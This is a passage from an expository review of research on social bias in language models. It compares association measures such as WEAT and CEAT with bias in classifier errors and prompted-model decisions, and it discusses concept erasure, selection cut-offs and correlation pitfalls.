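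Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen occupation. With BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Switching to another linear eraser would not help if the classifier is then retrained. Holstege and colleagues proved that erasers that remove the same directions, as LEACE and SPLICE do, lead to identical predictions when a linear classifier is retrained without a penalty on large weights.

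Debiasing the training data instead of the representations carries a similar risk. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on a selection of biographies with as many women as men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its share of women was 0.76 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.32 after fine-tuning on the balanced selection. When they then froze the model and retrained only its output layer on the original biographies, the correlation rose back to 0.70, which shows that most of the debiasing had been in the output layer.

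A stronger kind of erasure makes the representation statistically independent of group membership, so that no classifier of any kind can recover the group from it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue this by aligning the groups' entire distributions instead of only their means. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can achieve full independence without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proved that it is possible in an ideal case, where the information worth keeping is independent of the group. When the two are statistically dependent, as with profession and gender, no method can erase all the group information and still keep everything worth keeping.

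Results so far suggest that erasure is incomplete in practice. Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, applied a non-linear method to BERT's representations of the biographies. The true positive rate gap fell from 0.157 to 0.046, but the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. If the representations were fully independent of gender, the demographic parity gap would be zero apart from sampling error, so some gender information probably survived. Even with full independence, a true positive rate gap could remain, as it did for the 20 invented applicants in the first section, whose demographic parity gap was zero.

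### From scores to selections

Two groups with equal average scores may still be selected at different rates. Belrose and colleagues show that their condition guarantees "statistical parity" for linear models, by which they mean equal average outputs. If an employer interviews everyone above a cut-off, the selection rates depend on the top of each group's score distribution rather than on its average.

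Suppose that after erasure both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for men and 1.2 for women. With a cut-off of 2, about 2.3% of men and 4.8% of women pass. The men's selection rate is less than half the women's, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. With a cut-off of −2, the advantage reverses, and 97.7% of men pass compared with 95.2% of women.

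*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a guarantee that does cover selection, for yes-or-no decisions by a linear model when the two groups are equally large. If no linear rule can guess a person's group with an accuracy more than ε above chance, the demographic parity gap is at most 2ε. (The paper states the limit as 4ε because it adds the gaps for "yes" and "no".) In the example with unequal spreads, the best cut-off for guessing gender from the score is right 52.2% of the time, so ε is 2.2 percentage points and the gap can't exceed 4.4 points at any cut-off. A gap of 4.4 points is small if the employer accepts half of all applicants, but large if it accepts 3%.

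The guarantee fails when the model chooses between more than two outputs. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show this with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose an employer describes applicants by two numbers, which have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, with all four combinations of signs equally common. Both groups have a mean of zero on both numbers, and no straight line separates them. But a linear model that assigns applicants to four jobs can give each quadrant its own job, so that two jobs go only to men and two only to women.

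They also tested this on BERT's representations of biographies, after erasing gender with a linear method. As a worst case, they designed classifiers to reveal gender, and these could recover almost all of it through only four to eight output labels. When they trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish two occupations, the predictions revealed little about gender. They did not show that ordinary classifiers with many outputs reveal as much as the ones designed to reveal gender.

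Picking only the top answer can magnify a small preference. Suppose a model scores one man and one woman on skill, adds 0.1 points to the man's score, and picks the higher scorer. If their skills come from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the man wins about 53% of the time. On a shortlist of very similar applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.05, he wins 92% of the time, and if the two are identical he always wins. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe such a case in web search, where a university directory contains many nearly identical student pages. A search engine that uses biased embeddings could rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science, although the pages differ only in the name.

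The same thing happens when a language model always picks the most likely word. If it gives "John" a probability of 51% and "Mary" 49%, it picks John every time. Partial erasure may then leave every decision unchanged. Reducing the bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 removes 90% of the preference, but the man still wins whenever the applicants are otherwise identical.

### When a decision has to change

Removing an association must change a decision if the scorer stays the same, gives weight to what the edit removes, and the change in score moves the applicant across the cut-off or past a rival. For example, a woman with a skill of 1.2 who does not mention rugby scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3 under the original model, below the cut-off of 1. Deleting g raises her score to 0.8, which is still too low. LEACE raises it to 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.12, so she gets the interview.

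Removing an association cannot change a decision in three situations:

- The scorer gives no weight to what the edit removes. An association measure can then fall to zero without affecting any score.
- The scores change, but too little to move anyone across the cut-off or alter the ranking.
- The decision does not depend on the edited representation, for example because the employer trained a separate model on the original CVs.

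In other cases, whether the decision changes depends on the data and the model. Retraining can shift weight onto a proxy, a non-linear scorer can recover information that a linear edit hid, and a choice between several outputs can reveal the group even if a yes-or-no decision would not. Language models are non-linear and choose between thousands of possible next words, so we cannot predict from these theorems alone how erasure will affect their decisions.

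## Association scores compared with error gaps in trained classifiers

One way to learn whether associations affect decisions is to measure both in many trained systems and check whether they are correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this in 2020. They knew of no earlier study that had confirmed the link, although they counted 34 conference papers since January of that year that used WEAT or its adaptation to sentences.

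### Embeddings made more and less biased on purpose

A correlation can only appear if the systems differ in bias, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered ordinary embeddings in both directions. They used two methods:

- Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To reduce bias, they removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase it, they removed sentences that go against one. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
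- Attract-Repel moves embeddings after training. To reduce bias, it pushes "she" away from "housekeeper" and pulls it towards "analyst". To increase bias, it does the reverse.

They avoided the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues because it leaves most words with the same neighbours. They expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting any task.

For each altered set of embeddings, they computed WEAT scores, trained a system that used the embeddings without changing them, and measured its precision gap and true positive rate gap. They used WinoBias to test some systems on English coreference resolution, which here meant linking pronouns to people. Other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The English association tests measured whether male words are closer than female words to careers, maths and science. They ran the whole procedure once with word2vec,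 which learns an embedding for each whole word, and once with fastText, which also uses fragments of words. In all, they trained hundreds of models.

| Task and bias | Correlation with word2vec | Correlation with fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate, positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate, negative, for precision only |
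| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall | None overall |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected coreference to show the clearest link, because WinoBias and the WEAT lists both use common career words. They suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because words share fragments. The embedding of "childish" draws on those of "child" and "ish", so editing one word can affect many others.

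For English hate speech, higher WEAT scores went with larger true positive rate gaps after Attract-Repel but with smaller gaps after dataset balancing, and the two patterns cancelled out in the overall result. Even before any alteration, the precision gap depended on the choice of embedding. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

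The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer data points. The existing Spanish version of WEAT was unusable because most of its nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine, so the researchers wrote new word lists. Their test for bias against migrants relied on personal names, which are rare in tweets.

Besides comparing ready-made systems, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the associations directly, but this did not reliably move the classifiers' error gaps in the intended direction. They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

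### The same comparison with pre-trained models

BERT and similar models also split words into fragments, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that the link between association scores and error gaps would be even less clear in these models. Two studies tested this in 2022. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured associations with CEAT, which applies WEAT to words in real sentences, and with a score based on Kurita and colleagues' log probability method. They then fine-tuned each model on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and HateXplain, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a particular group.

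The researchers calculated how much association scores and errors varied between groups, then correlated the two variances across the models. Two association measures, two datasets and three kinds of group (gender, race and religion) gave 12 correlations, seven of them negative. The highest was 0.73, between the variance in log probability scores for race and the variance in errors on HateXplain. The corresponding correlation on Jigsaw was −0.37.

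Cao and colleagues suspected the measures were badly matched and tried several corrections. CEAT compares pleasant and unpleasant words, but the classifiers were trained to detect toxic comments, so the researchers replaced CEAT's word lists with 20 toxic and 20 "anti-toxic" words chosen from the Jigsaw data. All six correlations between CEAT and the classifiers' errors increased, and their average rose from 0.03 to 0.27. The correction had its largest effect on text the models generated, where the correlation between CEAT and toxicity for gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

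Other corrections helped less. For stereotypes about race, the correlation between StereoSet scores and stereotypes in the models' writing was −0.18. It rose to 0.08 when both measures covered the same groups, and to 0.02 when the models continued StereoSet's own sentences instead of text from Wikipedia, but neither value differs reliably from zero. For religion, filtering out toxic prompts raised the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of the models' writing from −0.42 to 0.11. Cao and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate even after such corrections, though nearly every correction raised the correlations.

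Delobelle and colleagues compared five models, all variants of BERT or RoBERTa, and found that the correlation between association scores and error gaps depended on the association measure. For five such measures, the correlation with the true positive rate gap on Bias in Bios ranged from −0.80 to 0.47. A version of WEAT that uses the embedding of the test word rather than the whole sentence was among the measures closely related to the gap. CrowS-Pairs was less closely related to two of the three decision measures in the study. Delobelle and colleagues regard the negative correlations as expected because a higher score on Bias in Bios means more bias, but that explanation works only if higher association scores mean less bias. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so even −0.80 could be due to chance.

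The association measures also disagreed with one another. Delobelle and colleagues scored BERT on 20 random selections of occupations with each of several bland templates, such as "There is the (blank)" and "The (blank) is there". Neutral templates would rank the selections in almost the same order. With embeddings of whole sentences, the rankings from some templates agreed only weakly, and a few were opposite. Embeddings of the test words alone gave more consistent results. If two association measures disagree about which model is more biased, they cannot both correctly predict which model has the larger gap in its decisions.

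### When the two measures concern different biases

The main objection to the negative findings is that the association and decision measures often tested different biases. One of the WEAT lists in the 2020 study tests whether men are associated more with maths and women more with the arts, while WinoBias tests whether a system is more likely to link male pronouns to physicians and female pronouns to secretaries. Both biases concern gender, but a model could have one without the other. The same problem weakened the evidence from studies of people, in which implicit associations predicted behaviour better when the association measured closely matched the behaviour.

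Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with WEAT words matched to each task's data. For WinoBias, they used the benchmark's male-typed and female-typed occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used a statistical measure to find words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of each group, then picked the suitable ones by hand. They added a comparison between tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English. By varying the settings of dataset balancing and Attract-Repel, they produced 45 sets of embeddings, which gave them more than twice as many data points as the 2020 study had.

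The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across both kinds of embedding and three measures of the gap: precision, true positive rate and F1, which combines the first two.

| Decision measure | Original WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African-American-sounding | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

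For coreference, the correlation therefore recovered almost completely with both fastText and word2vec. But with the original lists, even the moderate correlation Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec disappeared.

Katô and Miyao edited different words for each set of lists. To test the original lists, they altered the embeddings of words about careers, maths, science, family and the arts. To test the matched lists, they altered the embeddings of WinoBias's occupations and similar words. The strong correlation thus shows that changing how close "physician" is to "he" changes how a system handles physicians, but not that a general reduction in gender bias would do the same. Removing the measured association also didn't remove the whole gap. When the matched WEAT score was zero, the F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fit the stereotypes than on those that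 go against them.

The hate speech results did not recover, and Katô and Miyao could not establish why. They suggest that WinoBias and WEAT have nearly the same structure, since both test which occupation goes with which pronoun. Hate speech depends on more than individual words, because a tweet may contain a hateful word without being hateful.

The choice of decision measure can also hide an effect. If a detector links African-American-sounding words with hate, it will flag more tweets that contain them, including more harmless ones, which lowers its precision for that group. But it will also miss fewer hateful tweets, which raises its true positive rate. F1 combines the two, so it may barely change. More broadly, *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) compared many decision measures and traced the differences in their results to the choices built into each one. The use of F1 explains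 only part of the failure here, though, since the correlations for precision and the true positive rate were also weak.

### Faulty items and unstable scores

Matching the measures helps only if the tests are sound. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, a smaller pronoun test similar to WinoBias. They listed possible faults and checked for them in all 120 Winogender items and in random samples of 100 items from the other tests. The title comes from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial bias. The item opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, and the model must then choose between two unrelated sentences, one about an exchange student who is good at art and drama and the other about one who is good at football. The item has no clear stereotype to measure, treats nationality as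 race and misspells "Norwegian".

The share of items without any of the listed faults was low in most of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items without listed faults |
|---|---|
| StereoSet, one-sentence items | 6% |
| StereoSet, items with a separate opening sentence | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% |
| WinoBias, items that require knowledge of the world | 22% |
| WinoBias, items that grammar alone can settle | 38% |
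| Winogender | 58% |

Some faults are minor, such as a missing comma or a spelling mistake, but others affect what an item measures. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one, and another pairs "House burglars" with "women". A model's preference in such a pair is weak evidence of whether it stereotypes a social group. Delobelle and colleagues suspected that these faults explain why CrowS-Pairs correlated weakly with decisions, but they had no corrected version to test this with. Faults can't fully explain weak correlations, because WinoBias has many and still correlated strongly with matched WEAT scores.

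Scores can also differ between training runs of the same model. *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal's (2026) doctoral thesis on measurement, describes studies that trained the same model several times with different random seeds, which determine its starting values and the order of its training data. Gender bias scores for BERT varied considerably between seeds, as did CrowS-Pairs scores for Pythia, a family of generative models. Van der Wal points out that the measures may be unreliable, or the seed may affect which biases a model learns. In either case, a score from one training run does not reliably predict the score from another.

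The stage at which researchers take the score may also matter. Hosseinpour's master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, compares seven models before and after fine-tuning them to detect toxic comments. After fine-tuning, the models' ranking on a CEAT test of gender, career and family corresponded to their ranking on the false positive rate gap between comments mentioning men and women. This correspondence is useful for auditing a finished classifier, but it isn't evidence that the associations came from pre-training, because fine-tuning could have shaped both the associations and the errors.

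### What a correlation across models can show

Correlations depend on how much the models differ as well as on how strongly associations affect decisions. In the simplest case, where the gap rises in a straight line with the association score and other influences add random noise, the correlation is

correlation = b × S / √(b² × S² + N²)

Here b is the change in the gap for each unit of the association score, S is the standard deviation of the association scores across models, and N is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose b is 5 percentage points and N is 2 points. If researchers have made some models much more biased than others, so that S is 0.8, the correlation is 4 / √(16 + 4), or about 0.89. If they compare ready-made models with similar scores, so that S is 0.2, the correlation falls to 1 / √(1 + 4), or about 0.45, even though the effect of associations on decisions is the same.

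Statisticians call this restricted range, and it may have affected the 2022 studies. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 models in the study by Cao and colleagues had been debiased, so the models' bias levels may have been too similar. With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed the effect in the example. The models were also not fully independent, since they came from only about six families. Restricted range less easily explains the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who widened the range on purpose.

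Measurement noise lowers correlations further, as it does for the IAT. Researchers can reduce the noise by training each system several times and averaging the results. Katô and Miyao did ten training runs for each unaltered embedding, which let them estimate how much the gap varies by chance.

Shared influences can raise or lower the correlation between association scores and error gaps. Models trained on unusually sexist text may have both stronger associations and larger gaps, even if the gaps come from other features of the text. As van der Wal notes, a weak model may appear unbiased because it answers almost at random. Comparing weak and strong models could therefore make two unrelated biases seem to rise together. Fine-tuning on the same data can instead lower the correlation. If the data determine most of the gap, all the models end up with similar gaps, largely regardless of their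 original associations. A low correlation in that case would count against the strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis, but only for that task and those data.

An intervention can work even if changes in association scores do not correlate with changes in error gaps. Suppose a method halves every classifier's gap from 10 points to 5, while WEAT scores rise in half the models and fall by the same amount in the other half. The change in WEAT would have no correlation with the change in the gap, so developers could not use it to tell whether the method had worked. They would have to compare decisions before and after applying the method, as Steed and colleagues did for classifiers.

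Van der Wal calls a related test of the measure itself "intervention validity". If removing what a measure identifies as biased also reduces biased behaviour, the measure has probably captured something that matters. In the thesis, debiasing the input embeddings of a small language model reduced gender bias when the model compared sentences, for example in judging whether "A nurse is walking" is closer in meaning to the same sentence about a man or a woman. That task is much closer to an association test than to selecting job applicants.

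## Association scores compared with the choices of prompted language models

Prompting doesn't overwrite a model's associations with further training, so association scores might predict a prompted model's choices better than they predict the error gaps of trained classifiers. Two studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions. One found correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting. In the other, most models strongly associated certain surnames with high status, but the surname barely changed how they scored applications.

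### The same measure before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple suspected that earlier studies found weak links between associations and decisions because they measured the two differently, so they used one measure for both. They tested four generative models on sentences from WinoBias, each with a pronoun that could refer to either of two occupations. For the association score, a model continues a text that contains the sentence, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two occupations. For the decision score, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, either directly or after three worked examples.

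Sivakumar and colleagues measure selection bias, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. If a model picks "carpenter" in 70% of sentences with a male pronoun and 30% with a female one, the score for "carpenter" is +40 points. They average the absolute values of the scores, so male and female leanings don't cancel out. To measure bias transfer, they correlated the scores of 40 occupations before and after prompting.

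| Model | Average bias before prompting (points) | After prompting with three examples (points) | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

Correlations were just as high without the worked examples, and the correlation was 0.98 when Llama 3 8B was asked to reason step by step. All four models had undergone alignment training, but versions of two of them without it gave similar results.

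The correlation can be high even if the size of the bias changes. If prompting cut every occupation's score to a tenth of its original value, the correlation would be exactly 1. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell by about half, and its correlation was still 0.94.

Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the associations caused the choices. They edited Mistral by replacing the outputs of ten of its components with average values, which lowered its bias before prompting from 34 to 27 points. They did not report whether its prompted answers also changed.

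Part of the correlation also comes from using the same measure for both scores. Both are computed from the same sentences and concern which occupation the pronoun refers to. The result shows that a model answers this question similarly in two formats, but not that an association measured in one setting predicts a decision in another, such as choosing whom to interview.

The choice of occupations raises the correlation further, because WinoBias has 20 male-typed and 20 female-typed jobs and none in between. Suppose the male-typed jobs average +40 points both before and after prompting, and the female-typed jobs average −40. Suppose also that within each half the two sets of scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation over all 40 jobs is then

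40² / (40² + 10²) = 0.94

A correlation this high can therefore arise even if the two scores agree on nothing except which jobs are stereotypically male.

For groups other than men and women, Sivakumar and colleagues used questions from BBQ and a different bias score. In Llama 3 8B, the correlations were at least 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The age correlation means little because it covers only two classes, old and non-old, and a straight line always fits two points. The list may leave out weaker correlations, since it includes only the groups with statistically significant results.

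### Prompts meant to break the link

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to weaken the link by changing the prompt. Adding 100 worked examples that went against stereotypes, with extra examples for the most biased occupations, lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias from 27.8 points to 15.1, but the correlation was still 0.91. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered the bias only to 25.8 points, and two methods that had it explain or revise its answers raised the bias slightly.

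Another method first replaces the original terms with neutral placeholders, so that the model has to reason from the facts. This lowered the bias of Llama 3 8B to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95, which Sivakumar and colleagues count as a failure to stop bias transfer. But the size of the bias, which matters more to an applicant than the correlation, also fell in those models, for example from 28.2 to 18.0 points in Falcon 40B.

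When the researchers began the prompt by stating the opposite of the stereotypes for two occupations, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, the correlation became negative in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias fell to 9.3 points. In Llama 3 70B, it rose from 9.9 to 18.1 points because the model now favoured the opposite stereotypes more strongly than it had favoured the original ones. The correlation alone would suggest that the statement had worked in Llama 3 70B.

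### Chilean surnames and scored applications

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) measured associations and decisions with separate tasks. "Decision leakage" means that changing only the surname on an application changes the outcome. The study uses surnames from Chile, where research on more than four million Santiago residents has linked certain surnames to wealthy neighbourhoods.

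Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. In the association task, a model was given only a surname and divided 100 probability points among universities or types of secondary school that the person might have attended. These options were ranked by status, and the association score is the average number of points given to the high-status ones. In the main decision task, the models scored 192 invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the models scored it with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.

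Elite surnames are rarer than common ones, so a model might treat any unusual name as prestigious. To check this, Abdullah X added ten rare surnames with no known link to status. All eight models gave the elite surnames 8 to 62 more high-status points than the rare ones, so rarity can't explain the association. The table compares elite surnames with common ones.

| Model | Difference in association (points) | Difference in decision score (points) | Difference in decision score (standard deviations) | Equivalent within 0.10 |
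|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

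The last column reports an equivalence test. A difference that is not statistically significant could still be large if the study was too small to measure it precisely. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference big enough to matter. It has three steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter before seeing the results. Abdullah X chose 0.10 standard deviations.
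2. Test whether the data rule out an advantage of that size or more for elite surnames.
3. Test whether they rule out a disadvantage of that size or more.

Two groups count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. For GPT-5.4 Mini, that is about 2.8 points. The estimated difference was −1.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.1 to 1.1, so a disadvantage of more than 2.8 points for elite surnames remained possible. Failing this equivalence test therefore doesn't show that a model discriminates. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040), and it was small.

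Whether 0.10 standard deviations is negligible depends on the cut-off. If scores are normally distributed and 1% of applicants with common surnames clear the cut-off, an advantage of that size would mean that 1.3% of equally good applicants with elite surnames clear it. The common-surname rate would then be 77% of the elite rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a hiring study of 18 models, also suggests that small shifts in score can change who is shortlisted. However, in the five models that passed the equivalence test, the estimated differences were less than a third of the margin.

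Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and decision differences was 0.201. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong link or none. The correlation changes sign, to about −0.19, when the decision differences are measured in standard deviations instead of points. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair (ten pairs of elite and common surnames in each model), the correlation was 0.065. If the combinations were independent, the interval would be about −0.16 to 0.28, which would exclude a strong link.

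These correlations had little chance of being high, because the decision differences were close to zero in nearly every model and the remaining differences were mostly noise. The results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash favoured elite surnames by 62 points in the association task but by 0 points in the decision task. When Abdullah X allowed the models to reply that a surname was not enough information, Gemini still inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. Four models always declined to infer status, but their decisions weren't consistently more even-handed than Gemini's.

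Other versions of the decision task gave similar results. Abdullah X moved the names into the file's metadata, and separately removed the explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence. Neither change produced a significant advantage for elite surnames after correction for the number of tests. Qwen 3.7 Max scored files with any surname lower than files without one, but the penalty was not specific to one status group.

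The applications were synthetic and stated the relevant evidence explicitly, which real applications often don't. Abdullah X planned to repeat the runs, try an English-language version and test one model through another provider, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore apply to these models and prompts, and other wording might give surnames more influence.

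### Choosing between two people

Models show much more bias when they have to compare people and have little else to go on. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models that had gone through alignment training, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Their association test gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. For a list of wedding and office words, the score is

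bias = share of Julia's words that concern weddings + share of Ben's words that concern the office − 1

If three of Julia's seven words are about weddings and six of Ben's seven are about the office, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The maximum is 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

The matching decision test asks the model to write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. When results were averaged over the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed bias in each test, though the decisions were less biased than the associations. On BBQ, by contrast, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information for 98% of the ambiguous questions.

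To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in one prompt, so that each decision had its own association score. A one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision is 50% at an unbiased score, it is 73% at the maximum score. Association scores from OpenAI's embeddings also predicted GPT-4's decisions, but less well.

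Combining the tasks weakens the evidence for a causal link. If GPT-4 has just written "Julia" after "wedding", the word list itself could make the model more likely to give Julia the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision task may be less realistic because it mirrors the association test.

In the data of Bai and colleagues, larger models tended to have stronger associations, but bias in their decisions seemed unrelated to size. Ranking models by association would therefore not reliably identify the one with the least biased decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* also found that larger models tended to have stronger associations, using a medical version of the test.

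Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, adapted both tests to compare a person who writes in standard German with one who writes in a dialect. Some prompts named the variety each person used. Others showed the same Wikipedia text in both varieties. Ten models assigned adjectives to the two writers in one task and made recommendations in the other, such as which writer should visit a job-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

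Each task produced 120 results across six traits and two ways of presenting the dialect. Bias was significant in 113 of the association results and 117 of the decision results. When GPT-5 Mini was given the texts, its score for linking dialect with a lack of education was 1.0 in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task, where 1 is the maximum. A decision score of 0.91 means that about 95 of 100 recommendations fitted the stereotype. Standard German with random errors usually produced weaker associations than dialect did, so spelling mistakes were not the main cause.

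Friendliness was the one trait on which the models' associations and decisions differed. Surveys find that Germans regard dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions reflected this view, for instance by matching dialect writers with a chatty new colleague instead of a distant one. In the association task, however, 9 of the 14 significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendly adjectives. Trying to correct that association could have reinforced the stereotype of friendliness in the decisions.

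Bui and colleagues did not calculate how well a model's association scores predict its decisions. Both tasks also forced the model to contrast two writers with no information about them except their dialect. The high scores therefore don't show how much dialect would matter if the prompt also mentioned, for example, a degree and ten years of experience.

### Standard tests and ordinary writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether standard tests can identify the least biased model for everyday use. The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM for bias involving gender and occupation. One standard test used WinoBias, and another compared the probabilities of male and female next words after fragments such as "accountant is". To reflect realistic use, the researchers also had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows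 up to enter an occupation, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. They then counted the pronouns to determine whether each text was about a man or a woman.

They applied three measures to both the standard tests and the writing tasks: how far the model departed from an even split between men and women, how much it favoured men overall, and how closely it followed stereotypes. Among the three Llama models, the 13B version was the least biased on all three standard tests. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a model at random. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results. The published version, Lum (2025), reports no significant correlation between standard measures and those based on longer outputs.

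Using the same measure and occupations therefore does not guarantee a link. But Lum and colleagues compared models, while Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within each model, so both results can be true. A model may link nursing with women and carpentry with men in every task, yet be the most biased model in one task and the least biased in another. In Sivakumar and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models before prompting and the second least biased after prompting with three examples, despite a correlation of 0.97 across occupations.

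Prompt wording also affects the comparison. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts that mention gender or look like test questions make "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. A standard test that mentions gender and a request for a bedtime story that doesn't may therefore give different scores, even if the model's associations are the same in both.

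*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) found a closer link between embeddings and generated text. Stereotypes in LLaMA-2-Chat's embeddings correlated at 0.55 with those in the stories it wrote. For BERT, which filled in missing words, the correlation was 0.39 and fell just short of statistical significance. Neither task involved selecting or rating a person, so these figures concern representational harm more than allocational harm.

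### Evidence, comparison and closeness of the tests

Three differences in design can explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

| Study | Other evidence in the case | Form of the choice | Closeness of association test and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Grammar settles half of the sentences | One of two occupations | Same sentences |
| Bai and colleagues | Almost none | Two people, two roles | Nearly the same words |
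| Bui and colleagues | Almost none | Two people, two options | Same traits, different words |
| Abdullah X | Four kinds of relevant evidence | A score for each applicant | Same surnames, different question |

The effect of evidence is clearest in the study by Sivakumar and colleagues. In half of the WinoBias sentences, the grammar settles which occupation the pronoun refers to, and in the other half it doesn't. Prompting Llama 3 8B without examples reduced its average bias from 27.7 to 7.3 points on the first kind of sentence, but not on the second, where the bias went from 46.0 to 48.7. Similarly, the files in the Chilean study gave the models better evidence than a surname on which to base a score.

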